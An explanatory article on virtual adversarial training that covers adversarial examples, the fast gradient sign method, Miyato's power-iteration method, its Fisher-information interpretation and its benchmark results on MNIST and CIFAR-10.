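# Virtual adversarial training, from image classifiers to language models

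## Adversarial examples and the terms used here

Virtual adversarial training trains a neural network so that its output stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly, even in the direction that disturbs the output most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* as a regulariser, an extra term in training that guards against overfitting (fitting the training examples closely but doing worse on new ones). They tested it mainly on small images. Researchers have since applied the idea to text and to large language models, at first to improve accuracy and later to protect against harmful prompts. The name now covers two rather different procedures, and most of the terms needed to tell them apart come from research on adversarial examples.

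### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier maps an input x to one label from a fixed list. For images, x is a vector of pixel values. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, is a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels, so x has 784 numbers. A neural network returns a probability for every label, p(y | x, θ), where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network's answer is the label with the highest probability.

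The loss measures how badly a prediction fits the truth. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ. This gradient lists how fast the loss rises with each parameter. Training then moves θ a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

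Backpropagation, which computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, written g. Each entry of g corresponds to one pixel, and an entry of 3 means that raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Training changes θ to lower the loss on fixed images, but an attacker can keep θ fixed and change the image to raise the loss.

### The discovery

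Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a tiny change to a picture can change the label a network predicts, contrary to what most work on image recognition had assumed, even though the object in the picture stays the same. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that would make the network assign that label to x + δ, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. The exact smallest perturbation is too hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of δ and the loss of x + δ against the wrong label, searching for a weight at which the label flipped.

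The search succeeded for every network and sample that Szegedy and colleagues tried. The altered pictures shown for AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled them all "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compares adversarial perturbations with random noise, and this comparison matters most for later work. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, made MNIST digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its size, and a random direction almost never causes the errors that an adversarial one does.

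The perturbations also carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. They took adversarial examples made for the first network and enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1. These examples fooled the second network, trained on the same half, 98% of the time and the third network 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. At the original, smaller size, the rates were 26.2% and 5.9%. Transfer was much weaker across training sets, but it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

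They also tried mixing fresh adversarial examples into the training data as a remedy. A small network trained this way on MNIST reached a test error below 1.2% on unaltered digits, compared with around 1.3% for dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and 1.6% for a plain penalty on large weights. The obstacle was computation, because every adversarial example needed its own optimisation run.

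### Measuring a perturbation

Two measures of a "small" change are in common use. The L2 norm of a vector is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. For the vector (3, −4), the L2 norm is 5 and the L∞ norm is 4. An L∞ limit on an image caps the change to each pixel separately, however many pixels change. An L2 limit allows a large change to one pixel if the others barely change.

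A norm ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square. Projection moves a perturbation outside the ball to the nearest point in the ball. L2 projection shrinks the vector to length ε and keeps its direction, while L∞ projection clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has L2 norm 0.5, so L2 projection gives (0.06, −0.08), and L∞ projection gives (0.1, −0.1).

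When the input has many dimensions, the same ε allows much larger perturbations under the L∞ norm than under the L2 norm. A perturbation that changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 has an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8.

### One step up the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single calculation. Close to x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the perturbation:

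loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g · δ

where g · δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The loss at x is fixed, so the worst perturbation in the ball is the one that makes g · δ largest.

In the L2 ball, g · δ is at most the length of g times the length of δ, and it reaches that limit only when δ points the same way as g. The worst perturbation is therefore ε·g/‖g‖, the gradient rescaled to length ε, and it raises the loss by ε‖g‖. In the L∞ ball, each entry of δ can vary independently between −ε and ε, so g · δ is largest when every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of g. The worst perturbation is then ε·sign(g), and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

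For g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the L2 perturbation is 0.1 · (3, −4)/5 = (0.06, −0.08), and the loss rises by 3 · 0.06 + 4 · 0.08 = 0.5. The L∞ perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), and the loss rises by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The L∞ rise is larger because the corners of the square extend beyond the disc. The gap grows with the number of entries. If the pair (3, −4) is repeated to fill a gradient of 784 entries, the linear approximation gives a rise of about 9.9 for L2 and 274 for L∞, though it would have broken down long before the loss rose that much.

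Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on that growth. They argued that networks are too linear, so changes that are each too small to notice add up across the many inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets, scattered throughout the input space, in a highly nonlinear function. The evidence from Goodfellow and colleagues includes a logistic regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, that distinguishes 3s from 7s. For such a model the sign step is the exact worst case, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

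"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used the L∞ form and called it the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a strong design of the period) misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a related network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

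*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the linear explanation. Common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each one. The linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version share a region. In the paper's tests they did not, and the function bent more often along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This doesn't undermine the method, because its measured error rates do not depend on why the step works. But if the loss bends inside the ball, one straight step might not end at the point of highest loss, and several shorter steps, each with a fresh gradient, may find a point with higher loss.

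### Adversarial training, and two kinds of accuracy

The fast gradient sign method takes little compute, which made adversarial training practical. In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs perturbed to raise the loss against the true label. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its perturbed version, and recomputed the perturbation at every step so that it targeted the current network.

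Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has altered. The two can change independently. On MNIST, a large maxout network had a clean error of 1.14% without adversarial training and 0.782% with it, averaged over five runs. Its error on fast-gradient-sign examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a normally trained network of the same kind. The adversarially trained network therefore had a clean accuracy of about 99.2% and a robust accuracy of about 82%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error on these examples at 86% to 90%. A random vector is on average perpendicular to the gradient, so most noise does not raise the loss.

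Robust accuracy is defined for a stated attack because it can vary widely between attacks. The 82% holds for the one-step attack that the network had trained against, and a stronger search could lower it. In a more recent example from language processing, Li, Hogan and Shang (2024), in *READ*, attacked a model that reads a sentence and names the relation between two entities in it, such as employee and employer. Its clean accuracy on the Wiki80 test set was 96.1%. Its robust accuracy was 8.5% under TextFooler, an attack that finds the most important words and swaps them for similar ones until the answer changes, and 26.3%, 37.8% and 58.7% under three other attacks.

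### Training without labels

Adversarial training needs a label for every example because it chooses each perturbation to increase a loss that depends on the label. Labelling takes human work, while unlabelled images and text are plentiful. Semi-supervised learning therefore trains on a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one.

Miyato's method replaces the missing label with the network's own prediction on the clean input, using the full list of probabilities as the target. The worst perturbation is the δ in the ball that moves the prediction furthest from that target. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) explain that the name comes from the target acting as a "virtual" label for an example that may have no real one.

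The usual measure of how far a prediction has moved is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities. For a target p and a new prediction q, it is the sum over all labels of p · log(p/q). Suppose a network gives a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and after a perturbation gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 · log(1.5) + 0.1 · log(0.25), or about 0.23. It is zero when the two lists are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so exchanging the two lists in this example gives a different result, about 0.31.

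The virtual adversarial loss is the KL divergence between the prediction on the clean input and the prediction on the worst perturbed one. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus λ times the virtual adversarial loss on all examples, where λ is the regularisation weight. Miyato's papers use r for the perturbation, while later work mostly uses δ. The 2015 paper negates the loss, calls the result "smoothness" and maximises it, which is equivalent.

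Adversarial training has the same form. If the target puts all its probability on the true label, the KL divergence reduces to minus the logarithm of the network's probability for that label, which is cross-entropy. The two methods differ only in the target and in how they find δ. The single gradient step fails for Miyato's loss because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues instead use one round of power iteration, a standard technique that finds a matrix's dominant direction by repeated multiplication.

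Virtual adversarial training uses the network's own prediction as the target. Miyato and colleagues argue that this prediction will be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. That argument fits semi-supervised learning less well, because labelled examples are few. But the loss only trains the network to give nearby inputs the same prediction, which can be useful even when the network is wrong about some of them.

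### Embeddings, and a second meaning of "virtual"

Text can't be changed by small amounts in the way that images can, because there is no continuous range of words between, say, "good" and "bad". However, a language model first turns each token (a word or word-piece) into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers taken from a lookup table, and this vector can be changed by any amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore added δ to the embeddings. They noted that the perturbed embedding matches no word in the vocabulary, so no one could type it, and they proposed the method only as a regulariser.

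This observation gave "virtual" a second meaning. In *FreeLB*, a method for adapting pre-trained language models to particular tasks, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) call adversarial examples in the embedding space "virtual". Their loss nevertheless uses true labels throughout. Li and Qiu (2021) build on FreeLB in *TAVAT* and call the whole procedure virtual adversarial training. They describe their usage as "slightly different" from Miyato's, because they mean that the adversarial samples are virtual. *READ*, by Li and colleagues, also uses the term virtual adversarial training, and its formula likewise contains the ground-truth label. In this wider sense, common in language research since 2019, any gradient-based perturbation of embeddings counts as virtual, with or without labels.

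The older sense of the term is still used alongside the newer one. *Context-based Virtual Adversarial Training for Text Classification with Noisy Labels* (2022) follows Miyato in distinguishing virtual adversarial training from adversarial training by a perturbation that depends only on the model's output distribution. A method that ignores labels is appealing there because the paper deals with wrongly labeled training data. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) mixes the two senses. It defines the term by Miyato's label-free formula but lists TAVAT under it, while placing FreeLB in a different category.

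The mixture matters most for one description that a reader will meet often, that virtual adversarial training is a minimax problem solved by several projected gradient ascent steps. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Data Augmentation*, give it in nearly those words and cite Miyato's 2015 paper among their sources. A minimax problem nests two optimisations:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y, θ) ]

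The inner maximisation looks for the worst perturbation with the model held fixed, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to lower the loss under that perturbation. Projected gradient ascent does the inner maximisation by stepping up the gradient and projecting back into the norm ball, several times over. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, although the steps go up. The formula uses the label y.

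That is the wider sense. Miyato's method also has an inner maximization, but it maximizes the KL divergence from the model's own prediction and approximates the maximum with a single power iteration. The description has a different origin. In *FreeLB*, Zhu and colleagues use an almost identical sentence to describe adversarial training on the cross-entropy loss. They credit the minimax treatment to Aleksander Madry and colleagues and the earlier class of algorithms to Alexey Kurakin and colleagues. Both groups worked on images and used true labels.

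When a paper leaves the sense unclear, readers can determine it from the inner maximisation. If the true label y appears there, the method cannot learn from unlabelled text, whatever it is called.

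## Virtual adversarial training, 2015: smoothing a classifier without labels

The virtual adversarial loss is hard to compute because it requires finding the worst perturbation for every image at every training step. Most of Miyato's method is a way to approximate that perturbation with little computation.

### The objective

Let θ̂ be a frozen copy of the network's current parameters. The virtual adversarial loss at an input x, with sizes in the L2 norm, is

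D(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(y | x, θ̂), p(y | x + δ, θ) )

In the divergence D(x), the first argument is the virtual label and the second is the prediction that training adjusts. The objective is the ordinary loss plus λ times the average of D(x) over all examples, labelled and unlabelled.

In 2015 Miyato and colleagues called the negated loss "local distributional smoothness". In their 2017 paper they used the same name for the loss itself, so the quantity has the opposite sign. They also wrote the weight λ as α.

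The method has two settings, ε and λ. Miyato and colleagues fixed λ at 1 in all their experiments and tuned only ε. For MNIST with few labels, each training step of the 2017 version used a batch of 64 labelled images for the ordinary loss and a separate batch of 256 labelled and unlabelled images for the virtual adversarial loss.

Miyato and colleagues illustrated how a loss term that uses no labels can improve a classifier. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, which lay in clusters on a plane. Early in training, the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the virtual adversarial loss was highest along the boundary between the two predictions. After 10 updates the boundary still ran across the data. Further training moved it away from the points, until the network gave each cluster the label of the few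 labelled points inside it. Training on the ordinary loss fits the labelled points, and adding the virtual adversarial loss spreads their labels through regions dense with data. This helps only if the gaps between clusters are also the borders between classes.

### Why a step from the clean input fails

Goodfellow's one-step method has nothing to follow here, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean input.

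The network in the earlier example gives a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If a perturbation raises "cat" to 0.91, the cross-entropy against the true label "cat" falls by about 0.011, and if it lowers "cat" to 0.89, the cross-entropy rises by about the same amount. An attacker can therefore follow the slope of the cross-entropy to choose a direction. The divergence from the original prediction rises in both cases, by about 0.0006 and 0.0005, because it is at its minimum when the prediction is unchanged. Its slope there is zero, so finding the worst direction means comparing how fast the divergence curves upward along different directions, which requires second derivatives.

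### The shape of the divergence near the input

The second derivatives have a simple form for a classifier. Its last layer produces one real number per class, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Let C be the number of classes, p the list of clean probabilities, and a the list of changes that δ causes in the logits. Substituting these into the KL divergence gives, exactly,

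KL = log( Σ pₖ exp(aₖ) ) − Σ pₖ aₖ

For small changes this is close to half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability:

KL ≈ ½ [ Σ pₖ aₖ² − (Σ pₖ aₖ)² ]

If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a perturbation changes their logits by 0.2, 0 and −0.1, the probability-weighted mean of the changes is 0.08 and their variance is 0.022 − 0.0064 = 0.0156. Half the variance is 0.0078, close to the exact divergence of 0.0077. If a perturbation raises all logits equally, the variance is zero and the prediction does not change.

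To first order, the logit changes are a = Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each logit and a column for each input, whose entries give how fast that logit changes with that input. The variance in matrix notation is aᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)a, where diag p has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ holds all the products of pairs of probabilities. Putting the two together,

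KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, with H = Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at δ = 0. The curvature of the logits affects only third-order and higher terms.

Miyato and colleagues reached ½δᵀHδ from a general Taylor expansion, without needing an explicit formula for H. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive that formula in full in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. They identify H as the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input, which measures how sharply a probability distribution changes when something it depends on changes. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) had already used the same identity to build attacks.

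### The worst direction is an eigenvector

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …. None of the eigenvalues is negative, because a variance cannot be negative. Any perturbation of length ε can be written as ε(c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …), where the squares of the coefficients add up to one. The approximate divergence is then ½ε² times an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared coefficients. This average is largest when all the weight is on μ₁, so the worst perturbation is εu₁, the dominant eigenvector scaled to length ε, and it causes a divergence of about ½ε²μ₁.

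Computing u₁ directly is out of the question during training. For an MNIST digit H has 784 × 784 entries, about 615,000, and a full set of eigenvectors takes on the order of 784³ operations, about 480 million, for each image at each step. Power iteration avoids this. It starts from a random unit vector d and repeats

d ← Hd / ‖Hd‖

Each multiplication by H scales the share of d along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the share along u₁ grows relative to the rest. If H has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and d starts with shares 0.6 and 0.8, the shares become 0.949 and 0.316 after one round and 0.997 and 0.083 after two. Meanwhile dᵀHd, which can be at most 4, rises from 2.08 to 3.70 to 3.98. The procedure fails only if the starting vector is perpendicular to u₁, which a random vector practically never is.

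Even one product Hd seems to need the whole matrix. A finite difference gets around that. H gives the rate at which the gradient of the divergence changes, so Hd is approximately the gradient at a nearby point ξd minus the gradient at zero, divided by the small number ξ. The gradient at zero vanishes, so

Hd ≈ (gradient of the divergence at δ = ξd) / ξ

The gradient of the divergence is zero at zero perturbation, which rules out the one-step method but also saves a computation here, because the finite difference needs only one gradient instead of two. Rescaling to length 1 cancels the division by ξ, and one backpropagation yields the new d. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶ throughout. An exact way to multiply by a Hessian already existed, but they did not use it in 2015 because it was awkward to implement in some of the software libraries of the time.

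### Logistic regression by hand

For example, a logistic regression with two input features gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)). With two classes and logits θ·x and 0, the formula for H reduces to p(1 − p)θθᵀ. If θ = (3, 4) and p = 0.5 at the input, then H = 0.25·θθᵀ, a matrix with rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4). The example uses ε = 0.1.

Power iteration starting from d = (1, 0) gives Hd = (2.25, 3), which has length 3.75, so the new d is (0.6, 0.8). This is the direction of θ, so one iteration gives the exact answer. The finite difference at ξ = 10⁻⁶ gives the same direction, because the gradient of the divergence at ξd is about (2.25, 3) · 10⁻⁶.

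The perturbation is δ = (0.06, 0.08). It shifts θ·x by 0.5 and moves the probability from 0.5 to about 0.62. The top eigenvalue is 0.25 · 25 = 6.25, so the approximate divergence is ½ · 0.01 · 6.25 = 0.03125, and the exact value is about 0.0309.

Starting from (−1, 0) would have produced (−0.6, −0.8). The two perturbations cause the same divergence at p = 0.5 but not at other values of p. The quadratic approximation always gives them the same value, because ½δᵀHδ is the same for δ and −δ. For the same θ at an input where p = 0.9, the approximation gives 0.0113 for both, while the true divergence is 0.0129 for the perturbation that lowers the probability and 0.0099 for the one that raises it. The random start determines which one the method returns.

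The approximation also weakens as ε grows. At ε = 1 and p = 0.5 it gives 3.125, while the true divergence is 1.81.

### One training step

The whole procedure for a batch of examples is as follows.

1. Compute the clean prediction p(y | x, θ̂) for each x and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random vector d from a Gaussian distribution and rescale it to length 1.
3. Compute the gradient g, with respect to δ, of the divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction at x + δ, evaluated at δ = ξd. Replace d with g/‖g‖. Do this K times.
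4. Set δ = εd.
5. Compute the gradient, with respect to θ, of the divergence between the fixed clean prediction and the prediction at x + δ, treating δ as a constant.
6. Multiply that gradient by λ, add the gradient of the ordinary loss on labelled examples, and update θ.

The pseudocode in the 2017 paper leaves out step 4 and uses g/‖g‖ as the perturbation, so anyone who copied it literally would train with a perturbation of length 1 whatever the chosen ε. This is a slip, because the formula in the paper's text includes the factor ε, as do the 2015 paper's pseudocode and Terjék's restatement of the method in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019).

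Steps 1 and 5 deliberately ignore two dependencies. One is that the worst perturbation depends on θ, so an exact derivative of the loss would include a term for how δ changes with θ. Miyato and colleagues found this term too volatile for effective regularisation. When they dropped it, as Goodfellow's group had done in adversarial training, the network was smoother and generalised better.

The clean prediction also depends on θ. Holding it fixed improved generalisation further in the 2015 experiments, plausibly because training could otherwise lower the loss by moving the clean prediction towards the less reliable perturbed one. Terjék repeated one of the CIFAR-10 experiments with few labels and also found it important to hold the clean prediction fixed. But when he trained the critic that scores real and generated images for an image generator, he got better results by letting both predictions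 change. Holding the clean prediction fixed is therefore an empirical choice that suits classification, and the definition of smoothness doesn't require it.

Each training step takes K + 2 backpropagations: K for the power iteration, one for the gradient of the divergence with respect to θ, and one for the ordinary loss. With K = 1, that is three, compared with one for ordinary training. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of classes, and it grows with input size only as much as running the network does.

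### Why one iteration is usually enough

Miyato and colleagues used K = 1 in almost all their experiments. In the 2017 experiments, the virtual adversarial loss rose sharply from K = 0 (random noise) to K = 1, then levelled off. Test error on CIFAR-10 was no better with K = 2 or 4 than with K = 1. They concluded that the first eigenvalue must be much larger than the second, but cautioned that this is not guaranteed for other data or models.

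The formula for H is another part of the explanation, because it limits how many eigenvalues can be nonzero. The matrix diag p − ppᵀ maps the list (1, 1, …, 1) to zero, because adding the same amount to all logits changes no probability. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) points out that this is the only direction the matrix maps to zero if every probability is positive. With C classes, the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions in which it has any effect, is therefore C − 1, and the rank of H can be no higher. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) states directly that the rank in the input space is less than the number of classes. For MNIST, with ten classes, at most 9 of the 784 eigenvalues of H are nonzero.

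With so many input dimensions, a random start has only a tiny component along the top eigenvector. For a digit, the square of that component averages 1/784, and Zhang and colleagues cite a bound under which the chance of close alignment falls exponentially with the number of inputs. But the first multiplication by H removes everything in the 775 or more directions with eigenvalue zero. That leaves at most eight eigenvectors besides the top one, and the random start has, on average, equally large components along all nine. With two classes, only the top eigenvector is left, which is why the logistic regression needed a single round.

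*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the low rank of H to avoid power iteration. The method builds a C × C matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as H, finds its top eigenvector exactly, and converts that into an input perturbation. For CIFAR-10 the matrix is 10 × 10, while H is 3,072 × 3,072. The conversion is exact for the quadratic approximation, but it needs the gradient of every class's log-probability. That takes ten backward passes for CIFAR-10 and 200 for a dataset with 200 classes, compared with one for each round of power iteration. The method then keeps only the signs of the eigenvector's entries to fit an L∞ ball. This maximizes the quadratic approximation within the ball when H has one nonzero eigenvalue, but not in general. The perturbation doesn't depend on labels, but the training loss is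 cross-entropy against the true label.

The original method remains in use alongside such refinements. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a paper on recognising how radio signals encode their data, uses one step of power iteration with the finite difference, much as Miyato and colleagues did.

### The loss as a penalty on one eigenvalue

Replacing the maximum in the objective with its approximation ½ε²μ₁ gives

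ordinary loss + ½λε² · average of μ₁(x) over all examples

For small ε, the method penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix at each training input. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016) first gave this interpretation in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*. Miyato and colleagues could leave λ at 1 because λ and ε appear in this penalty only as the product λε². Doubling ε therefore has the same effect as quadrupling λ, and tuning one of them is enough.

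In the logistic regression, the top eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖θ‖², which is 6.25 at p = 0.5, 2.25 at p = 0.9 and about 0.25 at p = 0.99. Most of the penalty comes from inputs the model is unsure about. Training can reduce it by making the logits respond less to the input or by moving the decision boundary so that fewer inputs lie near it, as happened with the clusters in the plane. The same two factors matter with more classes. Zhang and colleagues bound the top eigenvalue by twice the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ), multiplied by the square of the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector.

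Terjék interprets virtual adversarial training as a form of Lipschitz regularisation. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. The KL divergence is not a proper distance because it is not symmetric. If a proper distance replaces it, the virtual adversarial loss is proportional to that ratio around each training point, and training pushes the ratio towards zero.

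It is less certain how far these readings apply at the radii people use. The error of the quadratic approximation can grow with the cube of the perturbation's length, while the approximation itself grows with the square, so the relative error can rise with ε. Zhang and colleagues measured the error on 500 CIFAR-10 images for four adversarially trained networks, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. For one network, ResNet18, it was 0.00068 against a top eigenvalue of 0.77, and they judged the error negligible. However, it would have been more natural to compare the error with the divergence itself, and adversarially trained networks are likely to be smoother than most. Miyato and colleagues used much more visible perturbations. In the 2017 paper, they describe images perturbed at the ε that worked best on CIFAR-10 as "on the verge of total corruption". At that size the eigenvector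 still gives a sensible direction, but λ and ε no longer act as a single setting, and Miyato and colleagues advise searching for the best pair when ε is large.

### Random noise penalises the sum

Setting K = 0 turns the method into random perturbation training, which keeps the prediction stable under random noise of length ε. When the noise direction is uniformly random, the average of δᵀHδ is ε² times the mean eigenvalue of H. In the logistic regression the eigenvalues are 6.25 and 0, so noise of length 0.1 causes an average divergence of about 0.0156, half of the worst case.

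The gap widens with the number of inputs. On MNIST, at most nine eigenvalues are above zero, so their sum is at most 9μ₁ and the average effect of noise is at most 9/784, or about 1.1%, of the worst case. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, it is at most 0.3%. This agrees with the 2015 MNIST comparison by Miyato and colleagues, who searched for the best radius between 5 and 15 for noise and between 1 and 3 for virtual adversarial perturbations.

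A larger radius or weight could make up for the weaker penalty from random noise, but the noise would still penalise the sum of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, where J is the network's Jacobian. Abbas and colleagues derived this for a network that predicts the mean of a Gaussian distribution. Small noise penalises the sum, which equals the sum of the squared entries of J, while the virtual adversarial loss penalises only the largest eigenvalue. (Their noise has standard deviation ε in every coordinate, so the sum is not divided by the number of inputs.) If one network has eigenvalues 6, 0, 0 at some input and another has 2, 2, 2, the noise penalty is the same for both, but the virtual adversarial loss is three times as large for the first.

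Miyato and colleagues argue that the largest eigenvalue is the better target if the true label probabilities vary about equally slowly in all directions around an input. A network that is much more sensitive in one direction is then wrong in that direction, and the loss concentrates on that error. If the true labels change quickly along some direction, the same loss blurs a real distinction.

One alternative explanation for the advantage over noise is that virtual adversarial perturbations produce steadier training gradients. Random perturbations differ from one draw to the next, whereas power iteration sends most random starts to nearly the same direction, up to sign. On MNIST, the gradient's standard deviation relative to its mean was up to three times as large for noise. To test whether this explained the whole advantage, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients of nine random perturbations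 at every update, which cuts the standard deviation due to the random draws by a factor of three. They also gave noise its own best weight, λ = 7. The noise-trained network still did worse than one trained with virtual adversarial perturbations at λ = 1, so erratic gradients can't account for all of the difference. However, the test used ε = 2 for both methods, well below the range of 5 to 15 in the 2015 search for noise, and at such sizes a larger λ may not fully make up for a smaller ε.

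### Independence from the parametrisation

Weight decay, the most common regulariser, adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, so its effect depends on how the model is parameterised. For example, a linear regression whose only parameter is a slope of 8 has a penalty of 64. If the model instead computes the slope as the cube of a parameter, that parameter is 2 and the penalty is 4, although the predictions are identical.

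For linear regression with noise variance σ², the virtual adversarial loss is ε² times the squared slope, divided by 2σ². Miyato and colleagues use the cubing example to show that this differs from weight decay, despite the similar form. Storing the slope the second way leaves the loss proportional to 64, because the loss depends only on how predictions change with inputs. So the model distribution that minimises the full objective is the same under any one-to-one change of parameters.

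This matters more for deep networks. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, doubling the weights and biases that feed one layer and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. Weight decay penalises the two versions differently, but the virtual adversarial loss is the same for both. Miyato and colleagues call this the most essential difference between their method and penalties on the weights, since ε has a fixed meaning for the network's behaviour. This invariance applies to the objective and its best solution, but the path that gradient descent takes still depends on the parametrisation.

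It also doesn't extend to the inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, ε must be 255 times as large to allow the same images. Miyato and colleagues first whitened the images for their 2015 experiments on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Whitening removes correlations between pixels and equalises their variance, so a ball that is round in whitened coordinates is stretched in the original pixels and allows larger changes along the patterns in which the photographs vary most.

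## What virtual adversarial training achieved on images, from 2015 to today

Miyato and colleagues judged virtual adversarial training mainly by its test error on unaltered images. By that measure, it was among the best ways to learn from few labels until 2019, when methods that distort images in realistic ways cut the error by more than half.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10 with every label

For the first MNIST experiment, Miyato and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 units. The network received each digit as a list of 784 numbers, without information about which pixels are neighbours. They set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 training images to choose each method's settings, then retrained on all 60,000 and averaged the test error over ten random initialisations.

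| Training method | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.11% |
| Random noise | 0.84% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ ball | 0.79% |
| Adversarial training, L2 ball | 0.71% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.64% |
| Ladder network | 0.57% |

On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the plain network made about 111 mistakes and the virtual adversarial one about 64. Random noise removed about 27 mistakes, adversarial training with true labels about 40, and virtual adversarial training about 47. With every image labeled, replacing the true label with the virtual one prevented only about seven more mistakes, and the number of mistakes had a standard deviation of about five across the ten virtual adversarial runs. The ladder network, whose score comes from its own paper, needs a special architecture that also learns to reconstruct its lower layers from noisy copies.

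The gain on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels was also moderate. A convolutional network's error fell from 6.67% with dropout alone to 6.30% with random noise and 5.81% with virtual adversarial training. A much deeper network, a 190-layer DenseNet, had already reached 3.46%.

### Few labels

The method helped far more when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits and 58,900 unlabelled ones, a plain network trained on the labels alone had an error of 21.98%, and virtual adversarial training reduced it to 2.33%. In the 2017 paper, Miyato and colleagues reduced the error to 1.36% by using a deeper network and adding noise to its hidden units. Random perturbations gave 6.81% in the same set-up. With 1,000 labels the gap was much smaller, with errors of 1.27% for virtual adversarial training and 1.58% for random perturbations. The best competing methods had errors of about 0.9% to 1.1% with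 100 labels, and most of them used generative models, which learn to produce images as well as classify them.

Later papers most often repeated a test that uses CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and treats the other training images as unlabelled. On a small convolutional network, the error was 18.56% with random noise and 14.87% with virtual adversarial training, averaged over three runs. A larger network lowered the error with virtual adversarial training to 14.18%.

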